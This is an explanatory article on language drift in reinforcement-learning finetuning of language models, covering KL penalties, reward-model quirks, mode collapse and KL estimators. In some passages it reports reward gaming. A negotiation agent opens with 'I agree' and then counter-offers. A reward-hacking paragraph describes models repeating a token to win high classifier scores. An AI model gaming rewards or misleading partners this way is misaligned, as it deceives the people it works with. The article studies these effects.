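# Language drift in reinforcement-learning finetuning of language models: what it is and how to measure it

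## What language drift is

In *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020) trained a small model to caption computer-drawn scenes of two children, Mike and Jenny. For one scene it produced "jenny is wearing a hat". They then trained it further by reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The score depended only on whether a second model could use the caption to pick the right picture out of two. After this training, the caption for the same scene became "it is camping camping [...] camping". On the harder test pairs, the second model picked the right picture a little more often than before, but people reading the captions picked it much less often.

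This kind of change is called language drift. It is a shift in a model's fluency, word meanings or behaviour that the reward does not require and that appears as training increases the reward. In that experiment, the reward measured whether the second model chose correctly but did not measure grammar, so the grammar could change.

Larger models can show subtler oddities. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, give an example of "Claudish", the idiosyncratic style of Anthropic's Claude models: "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land." This means that only owners can merge. We can't tell from such a sentence which stage of training produced the style. Firmer evidence about causes comes from models that researchers trained themselves.

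### From pretraining to reinforcement learning

Developers first pretrain a language model to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a very large body of text. In supervised finetuning (SFT), they train it to imitate example replies. In reinforcement learning, the model then writes its own replies, and a score called the reward determines which of them become more likely. Researchers call the model being trained the policy, because it defines a probability distribution over replies to a prompt. They usually measure drift against the starting model, a frozen copy from just before reinforcement learning.

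In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward comes from a reward model, a second model trained on human comparisons to stand in for human judgement. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) applied RLHF to summaries of Reddit posts. They showed people pairs of summaries and asked which was better, trained a reward model to predict the choice, and trained the policy to raise the reward model's score, a single number for the whole summary. People preferred the summaries from a model with 1.3 billion parameters to the human-written reference summaries 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times the size trained only by imitation. This improvement helps explain why developers accept the side effects of RLHF.

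Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with an automatic check, such as comparing the model's answer with the known one or running its code against tests. It suits mathematics and coding, where the model typically writes out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, before the answer.

A reward model scores the whole reply, so garbled text can lower the reward if the reward model has learned to penalise it. A reward that checks only the final answer puts no pressure on the reasoning. Sullivan and Koller trained a small Llama model with this kind of reward on school maths problems. In one problem, a man adopts a dog and takes it to a groomer who charges $100, less a 30% discount. The model's reasoning gives $100 as the cost of the dog, takes off $30, and concludes that the grooming costs $70. Because the final answer is right, confusing the price of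 the grooming with the price of the dog did not reduce the model's reward.

Most RL finetuning uses one of two algorithms. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) samples replies, raises the probability of those whose reward exceeds a second network's prediction, and limits how far each update can move the policy. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), common in RLVR, samples several replies to the same prompt and compares each one's reward with the group's average instead of a network's prediction.

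Two measures of change, KL divergence and perplexity, recur throughout the subject. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It is zero when the two agree everywhere, and it depends on which of them comes first, so "the KL between the policy and the starting model" is ambiguous unless the order is stated. Developers often subtract a KL penalty from the reward, and this penalty grows as the policy moves away from the starting model. Stiennon and colleagues used one to keep the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of output and to keep its summaries close to those the reward model saw in its own training. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a given text, on average per token, so a lower value means the text is more predictable to that model. One can measure the trained model's perplexity on human text or another model's perplexity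 on the trained model's text.

### Where the term comes from

The idea goes back to *Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017), which built agents that divide a handful of books, hats and balls by exchanging messages in English. The items were worth 10 points in total to each side, but each side valued them differently and saw only its own values. The team collected 5,808 negotiations between people, trained a model to imitate them, and then trained it further with reinforcement learning against a copy of itself, using the points it won as the reward. They updated only one of the two copies because, they wrote, "updating the parameters of both agents led to divergence from human language". As a further precaution, they followed every four reinforcement learning updates with one update on the human dialogues.

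Even with both precautions, the model's perplexity on held-out human messages rose from 5.47 to 5.86. Lewis and colleagues cautioned that this need not mean the model's English got worse, since a model that bargains differently from people will also assign lower probability to their messages. The same caution applies to many perplexity figures published since.

Their transcripts contain a clearer example. The version that combined reinforcement learning with simulating the rest of the conversation before each message often wrote grammatical messages that opened with "I agree" or "Deal" and then made a counter-offer, which frustrated its human partners. In the human data, such openings tended to come at the end of a negotiation, and partners rarely kept bargaining after them. Lewis and colleagues suggest that the model had probably learned to use them to get its offers accepted.

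Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019), in *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, made this side issue a research problem, and later papers cite them for the term. They had one model translate French into English and another translate that English into German, and rewarded only the German. The English decayed into strings like "table table table". One model also wrote "punk" for "child" in 15 of the 35 development examples where the English reference had "child", although nothing in the training data connects the two words. In the printed examples, the German still has "kind", the correct word.

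### Structural, semantic and pragmatic drift

Lazaridou and colleagues gave separate names to the failures illustrated by "table table table" and "punk", and to a third that is harder to catch. In their experiment, a speaker and a listener played a game. The speaker described a target picture, and the listener, who saw the target and a distractor, had to pick the target from the description. The pictures came from a set of 10,000 synthetic scenes, each with about six human captions. In the main version, the speaker and listener learned together. Afterwards, the researchers replaced the trained listener with people and collected 400 human choices for each speaker.

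Structural drift is damage to fluency and grammar. The "camping camping" caption is an extreme case. A milder one, "mike is jenny on the the tent", came from a speaker that was still trained on ordinary captioning during the game, but with a low weight on that task. Lazaridou and colleagues measured structural drift by the log probability that a separate language model assigns to the message.

In semantic drift, the sentence is well formed but no longer fits what it describes. One speaker used "tree" to mean the ground and produced "the tent is in the tree". The "punk" in the translation game is another example. The corresponding measure is the probability of the message given the picture, according to a captioning model that took no part in the game.

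In pragmatic drift, a sentence stays fluent and true, but the trained speaker and listener use it to mean something a human would not infer. In one example, a speaker sent "Mike has a hat" when Mike had a hat in both pictures. A human listener could only guess which picture was meant, but the trained listener chose correctly. Lazaridou and colleagues suggest that the pair had given the sentence a private meaning, perhaps that Mike has a *yellow* hat or something about the brightness of the pixels.

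The table gives results for five of their speakers on the harder picture pairs, where guessing would score 0.50. In the fourth row, the reward trained a separate component to choose among 20 captions produced by the frozen captioning model.

| Speaker | Correct choices, trained listener | Correct choices, people | Log probability of message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captioning only | 0.77 | 0.78 | −8.63 |
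| Captioning, then reward | 0.82 | 0.62 | −442.00 |
| The same with a KL penalty | 0.79 | 0.69 | −11.75 |
| Frozen captioning model, reward picks the caption | 0.83 | 0.86 | −10.02 |
| Reward only, no English data | 0.98 | 0.50 | not given |

The speaker with the best score in training was the one that no human could follow. The KL penalty repaired most of the damage to fluency but less than half of the damage to human understanding, so the two do not move in step. (The −442 probably exaggerates a little. Log probabilities add up over words, and a caption that goes on repeating itself loses points for length as well as for oddity.)

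Lazaridou and colleagues tested whether pragmatic drift could occur without other kinds of drift by restricting a speaker to human-written captions of the target picture, which ruled out bad grammar and false descriptions. When they used the reward to train only the component that chose the caption, the trained listener scored 0.88 and people scored 0.92. When they also trained the image-processing networks of both speaker and listener, the trained listener rose to 0.96 and people fell to 0.88. The four-point loss for people is modest, but neither of the two log-probability measures could have been expected to detect it, because every message was still a human-written caption of the target picture and neither measure takes the distractor into account.

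Jacob, Lewis and Andreas (2021), in *Multitasking Inhibits Semantic Drift*, use "semantic drift" for any use of a message that conflicts with its natural-language meaning, including some of what Lazaridou and colleagues would call pragmatic drift. They also give a simple model of how it happens. An instructor sees a triangle or a square and sends either "push red" or "push blue", and an executor presses a button. The reward depends on the shape and the button but not on the words, so two strategies earn full reward, one in which "push red" means push red and one in which it means push blue.

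Which one the pair ends up with depends on where it starts. Jacob and colleagues prove that training ends with the meanings reversed if the probability that the instructor sends the right command and the probability that the executor obeys a command add up to less than 1. For example, an executor that starts out obeying 60% of the time, paired with an instructor that is right 30% of the time, will learn to press blue on hearing "push red". The proof covers only simple agents with one adjustable number each, but it shows that drift does not require a flaw in the reward and can happen simply because the reward doesn't depend on which words the agents use.

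### Neighbouring terms

Four other terms overlap with language drift, and papers do not use them consistently.

The alignment tax is the loss of earlier abilities that comes with training a model towards human preferences. In *Language Model Alignment with Elastic Reset*, Noukhovitch, Lavoie and colleagues (2023) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer technical questions, using a reward model built from users' upvotes. Although programming is close to the skill being trained, the share of HumanEval programming exercises that the model solved at the first attempt fell from 11.0% to 7.8%.

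Catastrophic forgetting, in which a network that learns a second task loses the first, is an older and wider idea than language drift and is usually traced to McCloskey and Cohen (1989). Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, distinguish it from forgetting that reinforcement learning causes even when the set of problems never changes. As the model changes, so do the problems it can learn from and the answers it reinforces. To isolate this effect, they saved the successful answers from reinforcement learning runs and trained fresh copies of the model to imitate them, one in the original order and one in shuffled order. In coding, with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the copy trained in the original order finished 12.4 points below its own earlier best, averaged over problems, compared with 4.3 points for the shuffled copy. The original order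 led to a larger drop in all six of their settings.

There is no agreed line between forgetting and the alignment tax. *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* (2026) subtracts the trained model's average benchmark score from the starting model's and calls the result catastrophic forgetting, although its title uses the term "alignment tax". *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) offers a rule of thumb for separating the two: if careful prompting or a few worked examples bring the ability back, training has only suppressed it and the loss counts as tax; if nothing brings it back, the model has forgotten it. The test is easy and worth running, but it can only prove that an ability survived, because failed prompts may just mean that nobody tried the right one.

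Over-optimisation means training past the point where a rising reward-model score still means better replies. The negotiating agents of 2017 had a frozen practice partner, instead of a reward model, as the stand-in for people. Reinforcement learning raised their average score against that partner from 5.4 to 7.1, but lowered it against real people from 4.7 to 4.3, largely because more people walked away without a deal.

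Reward hacking is earning a high reward without doing the job the reward was meant to measure. Sullivan and Koller cite models that learned to repeat one token because a sentiment classifier, which supplied the reward, scored the result highly.

Noukhovitch and colleagues treat most of these problems as a single phenomenon "known as reward hacking, alignment tax, or language drift", which they also call over-optimisation. Grouping them is reasonable when designing a remedy, since keeping the policy near its starting model should help with all of them (their method periodically resets the policy). It is less useful for measurement, because a test for one problem can miss another. The negotiating agents lost points with people while writing mostly fluent English, and "Mike has a hat" would pass any test of grammar or truth.

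Sullivan and Koller, by contrast, grant that the repeated token is language drift "in the narrowest sense" but exclude such gibberish from their analysis to study new ways of writing that are internally coherent. The distinction is sensible but hard to apply by eye. "It is camping camping" looks like the kind of output they exclude, yet the listener trained alongside that speaker picked the right picture 82% of the time, compared with 77% for ordinary captions, so the repetition had not stopped the captions from carrying information.

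## How drift enters an RLHF pipeline

Drift builds up over many repetitions of the same training step. It can enter because the reward model's score may favour the wrong thing, or because the KL penalty prevents less of it than one might expect.

### One training step

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 to continue passages from books in a given style and to summarise news articles and Reddit posts. One step of their training goes like this:

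1. The policy gets a prompt x, such as a news article, and generates a reply y by sampling one token after another.
2. The reward model takes the prompt and the reply and outputs a single number, r(x, y).
3. The training code works out how probable that same reply is under the policy and under the starting model, takes the logarithm of the ratio, multiplies it by a constant β, and subtracts the result from the score.
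4. PPO updates the policy's weights, using this result as the reward.

Each of their main training runs used two million replies. Training therefore maximises the average of

r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) )

where π is the policy and π₀ the starting model. A reply that has become ten times as probable as it was at the start loses 2.3β, and one that has become a hundred times as probable loses 4.6β. The average of the log-ratio over the policy's own replies is the KL divergence with the policy first and the starting model second, which developers have to estimate from samples. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook, describes this penalty as the most popular way of restraining RLHF as of 2026.

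### The optimum of the objective

It is possible to work out exactly which policy would score best on this objective. Take a single prompt, so that x can be left out, and write the average as a sum over all possible replies:

J(π) = Σ π(y) [ r(y) − β log( π(y) / π₀(y) ) ]

Now define a new distribution by multiplying each reply's starting probability by exp(r(y)/β), and dividing by the total, Z, so that the probabilities add up to one:

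π*(y) = π₀(y) exp( r(y)/β ) / Z

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(y) = β log( π*(y)/π₀(y) ) + β log Z. When we put this into J, the π₀ terms cancel and leave

J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*)

Z does not depend on the policy, and a KL divergence is never negative, so J is highest when the policy equals π*. Ziegler and colleagues state this result without deriving it. *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models* (Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues, 2022) gives a proof.

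*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) interprets the formula as Bayes' rule. The starting model is the prior, the reward is the evidence, and π* is the posterior. On this view, ideal RLHF training reweights the starting model's distribution, and the weight on each reply depends only on its reward.

### A tic in one reply out of a hundred

Suppose a verbal tic, such as a pet phrase or the mentions of goblins that OpenAI found in its models' replies, appears in 1% of the starting model's replies, and the reward model adds 0.5 to the score of any reply that contains it. Ziegler and colleagues scaled their reward model's scores to have a standard deviation of 1 on the starting model's replies, so on their scale this bonus would be half a standard deviation.

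The odds of the tic start at 1 to 99 and are multiplied by exp(0.5/β) at the optimum. With β = 0.1, the multiplier is exp(5), or about 148, so the odds become 148 to 99 and the tic appears in about 60% of replies. With β = 0.5, the multiplier is 2.7, and the tic appears in about 2.7% of replies.

| β | Factor on the odds | Replies with the tic at the optimum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.7 | 2.7% |
| 0.2 | 12 | 11% |
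| 0.1 | 148 | 60% |
| 0.03 | about 17 million | over 99.99% |

The two lowest values of β are realistic, since Ziegler and colleagues used 0.1 for news summaries and 0.03 for Reddit summaries. At β = 0.1, the optimum is 60% because going to 100% would add 0.20 to the average reward but 0.25 to the penalty.

Unlike the example, real runs stop before they reach the optimum. Ziegler and colleagues measured the gap with a 124-million-parameter model and a known reward, for which they could estimate the best achievable score at each KL divergence. The gap was still significant after two million replies, and longer training closed most of it. A tic that starts in 1% of replies appears in only about ten of a batch of 1,024, so it should spread slowly at first and faster once it is common. Its share at the end of a run then depends on when the developer stops training, which the formula ignores.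 Some developers also adjust β during training to hold the KL divergence near a target, which moves the optimum.

### Errors and odd preferences in the reward model

The summarisation runs produced something close to the tic. The starting model opened its summary by copying the first three words of the source for 1.3% of Reddit posts and 10.4% of news articles. After training on 60,000 human comparisons, it did so for 28.3% and 77.6%. The odds of copying grew about thirtyfold in both cases. If the Reddit run had reached its optimum, a reward advantage of just 0.1 would explain the change (0.03 times the logarithm of 30). For the news run, the advantage would be 0.34. This calculation is rough because the researchers kept retraining the reward model during the run, but it shows that even a slight preference can change a model's behaviour.

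The trained models had become copiers in general. Whole sentences in their summaries came straight from the source 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news. The instructions told labellers to penalise inaccuracy and redundancy but did not mention copying. Ziegler and colleagues suspect that some labellers used copying as a quick check of accuracy, which would explain why labellers preferred the model's Reddit summaries to the human-written ones 96% of the time. The reward model may have learned the labellers' behaviour quite well, in which case the fault lay in the labels. (Copying did have a benefit. The researchers judged 26 of 30 of the model's Reddit summaries accurate, compared with 8 of 30 from a model trained by imitation.)

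Such labels are also noisy. When choosing the best of four Reddit summaries, the researchers agreed with each other about 60% of the time and with the hired labellers 46% of the time. Random guessing would give 25% agreement.

Tone can shift in the same way. For another task, labellers chose the most "positive and happy" continuation of a passage from a book. In one passage, three people approach a constable at a police station counter. The paper prints three random continuations from the trained model, and someone smiles at the visitors in all of them, whereas nobody smiles in the three from the starting model. Smiling is an easy way to convey happiness in a couple of dozen tokens. Three samples prove little, but they are what one would expect if the policy had found an easily produced feature that the reward model scores highly.

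The best-known spurious preference is for longer replies, and *A Long Way to Go* (2023) examines how length and reward go together in RLHF. Length differs a little from a tic because every reply has a length, so the whole distribution can shift. Suppose the starting model's reply lengths are normally distributed, with a mean of 100 words and a standard deviation of 30, and the reward model adds 0.05 for every ten words. At the optimum, the mean rises by the variance times the reward per word, divided by β. The average reply therefore grows to 145 words with β = 0.1, and to 109 with β = 0.5. Each reply may still look normal, so a reader who checks them one at a time could easily miss the change.

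### Features the reward ignores

In the book-continuation tasks, labellers judged only style. Ziegler and colleagues say they relied on the KL penalty "to encourage coherence and topicality". The formula for π* partly supports this, since a feature keeps exactly the frequency it had in the starting model if it has no effect on the reward and no statistical link to anything that does.

Few features of language vary independently of each other. If the starting model's cheerful replies contain more exclamation marks than its other replies, rewarding cheerfulness will increase the number of exclamation marks, even if the reward model gives them no weight.

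Without a penalty, nothing in the objective preserves the features that the reward ignores. Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues showed this with a small version of GPT-2 that wrote passages of 40 tokens. In one task, the reward was 1 if a sentiment classifier labelled the passage positive and 0 otherwise. They trained one copy on the reward alone and another with a KL penalty, adjusting its strength to keep the divergence near 6 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). Distinct-1 in the table is roughly the share of words in a passage that are not repeats.

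| Model | Share classed as positive | Distinct-1 | KL from starting model, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.17 | 0.86 | 0.01 |
| Reward only | 1.00 | 0.27 | 80 |
| Reward with KL penalty | 0.98 | 0.85 | 6 |

A Distinct-1 of 0.27 means that a forty-word passage contains about eleven different words. The classifier accepted every such passage, so repetition carried no penalty.

In another of their tasks, the reward was 1 if the passage contained the word "WikiLeaks". Samples from the model trained without a penalty mention WikiLeaks early on and then repeat "committee chair" to the end. Once the word has appeared, the rest of the passage has no effect on the reward.

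Drift does not always lead to repetition, however. In the same study's negative-sentiment experiment, the model trained without a penalty also reached a perfect score and a KL of 70 nats, but its Distinct-1 was 0.83, almost the same as at the start. Two runs can therefore end up a similar distance from the starting model with quite different damage to their text.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley argue that collapse would happen even with a perfect reward. If one reply scores higher than all others, the policy with the highest average reward gives that reply every time. They consider this a flaw in the objective, since a language model should produce a range of text. One commenter on *RL with KL penalties is better seen as Bayesian inference*, a blog post based on their paper, argued instead that a model should usually give the answer that looks best, and that developers who want variety should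 include it in the reward. Another replied that human feedback may never be reliable enough for that, so staying near existing text limits the harm from bad feedback. The second argument seems stronger for current RLHF, because the reply a reward model scores highest may well be one it scores wrongly.

Training tends to collapse onto a single reply even when several share the top reward, although any mix of them would score equally well under the unpenalised objective. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) proves this for a simplified policy that chooses among several right answers and a wrong one. The policy ends up giving a single answer with probability 1 when it is trained by GRPO or the simpler REINFORCE method, without a KL penalty and in sufficiently small steps. Whichever right answer happens to come up more often gets more reinforcement, so it comes up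 more often still. The outcome can therefore depend on chance as well as on the starting point, which decided between two equally rewarded codes in the "push red" example.

### Narrow prompts and shared weights

The reward and the penalty apply only to the prompts used in training. If those prompts are all Reddit posts, the objective contains no term for how the policy answers a legal question. A narrow set of prompts also leaves out cases where a habit would be a mistake. For example, a reward model might correctly score bullet points high in shopping advice and low in a letter of condolence, but a policy trained only on shopping advice never receives the low score.

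The policy uses the same weights for every prompt, so an update that makes a phrase more likely in one setting can make it more likely elsewhere. Lambert reports indirect evidence of this from experiments by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, who fine-tuned models on a new task and measured how far each had moved from its starting model on that task's prompts. This distance accounted for 96% of the variation in how much ability the models lost on earlier tasks, even though it was measured without prompts from those tasks. The result concerns lost abilities rather than verbal tics, and the correlation doesn't show which habits will spread. But it suggests that changes to a model's behavior on the training prompts usually affect its behavior on other prompts too.

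The effects that carry over can also be useful. Lambert cites an experiment by Chu and colleagues in which a model was trained to navigate using absolute directions and then tested with relative ones. Reinforcement learning on absolute directions raised per-step accuracy with relative directions from 80.8% to 91.8%, while supervised finetuning cut it to 1.3%.

### Model outputs as later training data

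Developers can use a trained model's replies as supervised finetuning examples for its successor. If they do, the successor starts with its predecessor's habits, and the KL penalty measures distance from a model that already has them.

The tic example shows how this could add up at the cautious setting, β = 0.5. Suppose each new model learns to imitate its predecessor's replies perfectly and then trains against a reward model with the same half-point preference. The share of replies with the tic rises from 1% to 2.7% in the first round, and to 6.9%, 17%, 36% and 60% in the next four. Each round multiplies the odds of the tic by the same factor, so five rounds at β = 0.5 end exactly where one round at β = 0.1 would.

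In practice, developers mix in other data, filter the replies and change their reward models, all of which could slow or stop this drift. But KL measured within any one round would look small. The same arithmetic applies if a developer moves the reference point without supervised finetuning, for instance by measuring the penalty from an earlier reinforcement learning checkpoint, an option Lambert mentions.

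### Loss of variety at the optimum

The KL penalty prevented the repetition in the sentiment experiment, but it did not fully preserve variety. Self-BLEU, a measure of how much samples overlap, was 0.81 for the starting model, 0.95 after training on the reward alone, and 0.91 after training with the penalty.

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that the penalised objective can itself favour such a loss, even if training finds the optimum perfectly. By "mode collapse" they mean that the policy fails to give high probability to all of the high-reward replies. Their argument compares two replies to the same prompt. Z cancels, which leaves

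log( π*(y₁) / π*(y₂) ) = log( π₀(y₁) / π₀(y₂) ) + ( r(y₁) − r(y₂) ) / β

When the rewards differ, how strongly training favors the better reply depends on the size of the gap relative to β. If two replies were equally likely at the start and their rewards differ by 0.1, then with β = 0.1 the better one becomes 2.7 times as likely as the other. With β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as commonly used, it becomes 2.7 × 10⁴³ times as likely, so the model in effect never produces the other reply.

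When the rewards are equal, as they are for correct answers in most RLVR, the last term is zero and β doesn't affect the answers' relative probability. A correct solution that was fifteen times rarer than another at the start is still fifteen times rarer at the optimum. Lowering β might be expected to free the policy to explore, but it doesn't make the rarer solution any more likely relative to the other. It seems a stretch to call this a loss of variety, since the imbalance was there before training.

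The argument therefore holds only if the reward gaps are large compared with β, or if the good replies have equal rewards and very unequal starting probabilities. Otherwise the optimal policy can give varied replies, for example when good replies have similar rewards and were about equally likely initially. The mathematics also describes the best possible policy, which a real run may not reach. GX-Chen and colleagues come to a similar conclusion for a penalty that uses the KL divergence with its arguments in the opposite order.

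Some other results seem to contradict theirs. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse, because π* gives some probability to every reply that the starting model could produce. That is true, but a reply with a probability of one in 10⁴³ will almost never be sampled. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) complements this result by proving that a large enough reward gap relative to β will bring the share of a single solution strategy arbitrarily close to 100%. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes collapse to maximising average reward and treats the KL penalty as a force against it that needs careful tuning. This is compatible with the formula for π*, in which a larger β always brings the optimum closer to the starting model.

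The experiments of GX-Chen and colleagues fit their theory imperfectly. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model to output either 1 or 2 at random, with a reward of 1 for either answer. With ordinary KL penalties, all but one of the runs ended up giving a single answer, usually 1, which the starting model already preferred. Since the rewards were equal, the optimum should have kept the starting ratio of 1s to 2s, so any run that settled on 2 moved away from the optimum. The penalties in these runs were weak (β between 0.001 and 0.03), so self-reinforcing chance, as in the proof about training without a penalty, is a plausible explanation.

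In a second experiment, a chat model was trained with GRPO against a reward model and tested on creative questions. The average number of distinct answers went from 4.01 to 3.96, a change well within the margin of error. A measure of variety in meaning fell from 0.220 to 0.193, while a measure of variety in wording rose.

Entropy, a common measure of how spread out a model's outputs are, can exaggerate the loss of variety. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026) points out that entropy also falls when a model stops giving wrong answers. Suppose a model gives each of two correct answers 20% of the time and spreads the other 60% over dozens of wrong ones. If training removes the wrong answers and leaves the correct ones at 50% each, entropy drops sharply, even though the correct answers are as varied as before.

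## Measuring the distance from the starting model

Most RLHF code already computes a KL divergence for the penalty, so KL is often a developer's first measure of drift. According to *Lecture 10*, which accompanies Lambert's RLHF Book, practitioners watch the KL curve during training, and a very large value usually means a bug or a broken model. Smaller values are harder to interpret, partly because two people can measure the same pair of models and get quite different numbers.

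### From whole replies to tokens

For a single prompt x, the KL divergence in the RLHF penalty is

KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y|x) log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) )

where the sum runs over every possible reply y. Nobody can compute this directly, because the number of possible replies grows exponentially with their length. But the probability of a reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it, so the logarithm of the ratio is a sum over tokens. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, write the result as

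KL(π ‖ π₀) = average over replies from π of ( KL₁ + KL₂ + … + KL_T )

where KLₜ compares the two models' predictions for token t, given the earlier tokens of that reply, and T is the reply's length.

Developers estimate the distance from the starting model by averaging the log-ratio used in the penalty over a sample of the policy's replies. Because all the text comes from the policy, the measurement leaves out any context that the policy no longer reaches.

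For replies of a fixed length, the KL per reply is the length times the average KL per token. An average of 0.01 nats per token therefore gives 2 nats for a 200-token reply and 20 nats for a 2,000-token chain of thought.

### The two directions

Suppose there are only three possible next tokens. The starting model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the trained policy gives them 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05. With the policy first, the KL is

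0.8 log(0.8/0.5) + 0.15 log(0.15/0.3) + 0.05 log(0.05/0.2) = 0.376 − 0.104 − 0.069 = 0.203 nats

With the starting model first, it is

0.5 log(0.5/0.8) + 0.3 log(0.3/0.15) + 0.2 log(0.2/0.05) = −0.235 + 0.208 + 0.277 = 0.250 nats

The two numbers are close here because the models are still fairly similar. They differ much more when one model gives almost no probability to a token that the other produces often. If the policy gives the third token a probability of 0.0001 and the second 0.1999, the policy-first KL rises only to 0.294, while the start-first KL rises to 1.41. If instead the policy gives a probability of 0.2 to a token that had 0.0001 under the starting model, that token alone adds 1.52 nats to the policy-first KL and almost nothing to the start-first KL.

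Policy-first KL is good at detecting new habits, such as gibberish or a pet phrase that the starting model rarely used, while start-first KL is better at detecting things the policy has stopped doing. RLHF penalises and logs policy-first KL, which is convenient to estimate because training already samples replies from the policy.

Researchers name the two directions of KL inconsistently. Lambert calls the policy-first version "reverse KL", whereas Tang and Munos use "reverse" for the start-first version. Comparing figures from two papers therefore requires checking the formula in each.

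### Estimating KL from samples

Training code often stores probabilities only for the tokens the policy sampled. *Approximating KL Divergence* (Schulman, 2020), a blog post that many implementations follow, describes three ways to estimate the policy-first KL from these probabilities. Let r = π₀/π be the starting model's probability for the sampled token divided by the policy's.

- k1 = −log r. This is unbiased, meaning that its average is the true KL. But individual values are often negative, so the estimate is noisy.
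- k2 = (log r)²/2. This is never negative and usually less noisy, but it is biased.
- k3 = (r − 1) − log r. The average of r over the policy's own samples is 1, so adding r − 1 to k1 leaves the average unchanged. The result is never negative, because log r is never more than r − 1.

In the three-token example they come out as follows.

| Token | Policy's probability | r | k1 | k2 | k3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
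| First | 0.80 | 0.625 | 0.470 | 0.110 | 0.095 |
| Second | 0.15 | 2 | −0.693 | 0.240 | 0.307 |
| Third | 0.05 | 4 | −1.386 | 0.961 | 1.614 |
| Average | | 1 | 0.203 | 0.172 | 0.203 |
| Standard deviation | | | 0.551 | 0.187 | 0.332 |

Schulman compared the estimators on two bell curves. When the true KL was 0.005, the standard deviation of k1 was 20 times the true value, compared with 1.42 times for k2 and k3, and the bias of k2 was only 0.2%. To get the standard error down to 10% of the true value, one would need about 40,000 samples with k1 and 200 with k3. When the true KL was 0.5, k1 was only slightly noisier than the others and k2 was 25% too high. (In the three-token example k2 is 15% too low, so the bias can go either way.)

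k3 is a better estimator than k1 for the bell curves but not in general, though Schulman concluded that it "appears to be a strictly better estimator". In the version of the example where the third token's probability has fallen to 0.0001, that token has an r of 2,000 and a k3 of about 1,991. A batch of 1,000 tokens will miss it about 90% of the time, and k3 will then average about 0.095 instead of the true 0.294. In this example, the standard deviation of k3 is about 20, compared with 0.36 for k1. So k3 can be very inaccurate when the policy almost never produces something the starting model often produced, which is common in a policy that has lost variety.

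A more reliable option is to sample the replies but compute the KL at each position exactly, using both models' probabilities for the entire vocabulary. *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) develops this approach, which needs more memory but removes the noise caused by the choice of token at each position and cannot give a negative result.

Inverting the ratio is another easy mistake. *SeRL* (2025), a paper on reinforcement learning with limited data, prints all three formulas with π/π₀ where r should be. For tokens sampled from the policy, this gives k1 the wrong sign, which a developer would probably notice. But in the three-token example, it changes k3 from 0.203 to 0.165, which still looks plausible.

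### Why a good estimate can give a wrong gradient

A KL penalty can go in either the reward or the loss. *SeRL* describes RLOO and Reinforce++ as subtracting k1 from the reward, and GRPO as adding k3 to the loss, which training reduces by following its gradient. Although k3 is an unbiased estimate of KL, its gradient is not an unbiased estimate of KL's gradient.

The reason is that KL is an average over the policy's own samples. Changing the weights changes the value of k for each sample, and it also changes how often each sample occurs. Automatic differentiation accounts only for the first effect. The full gradient has two terms:

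∇KL = average of ( ∇k + k ∇log π )

Tang and Munos work out the effect of leaving out the second term. For k1, the remaining term is ∇log π. Its average is Σ π ∇log π = Σ ∇π, which is zero because the probabilities add up to 1. So putting k1 in the loss adds noise but, on average, no penalty. For k2, the remaining term equals the correct gradient, even though k2 itself is a biased estimate of the KL. For k3, the remaining term is the gradient of the start-first KL. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) derives the same three results.

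| Estimator | Its average | What it reduces when used as a loss |
|---|---|---|
| k1 | Correct | Nothing |
| k2 | Biased | Policy-first KL |
| k3 | Correct | Start-first KL |

Putting k1 in the reward works because reinforcement learning multiplies the reward by ∇log π, which supplies exactly the term that was missing.

The error matters more at larger distances. When Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on maths problems, k3 in the loss and the correct gradient gave similar reward for a given KL. They suggest this is because the policy stayed close to its starting point, where the two gradients point in nearly the same direction. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter model to match a 70-billion-parameter one, where the KL starts out large. The correct gradient reduced the KL steadily, while k3 in the loss made little progress.

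They also found a second error in commonly used code. A token affects which tokens come later, and so affects the KL at later positions, but a loss computed token by token ignores this effect. Including it reduced the KL faster in the same experiment.

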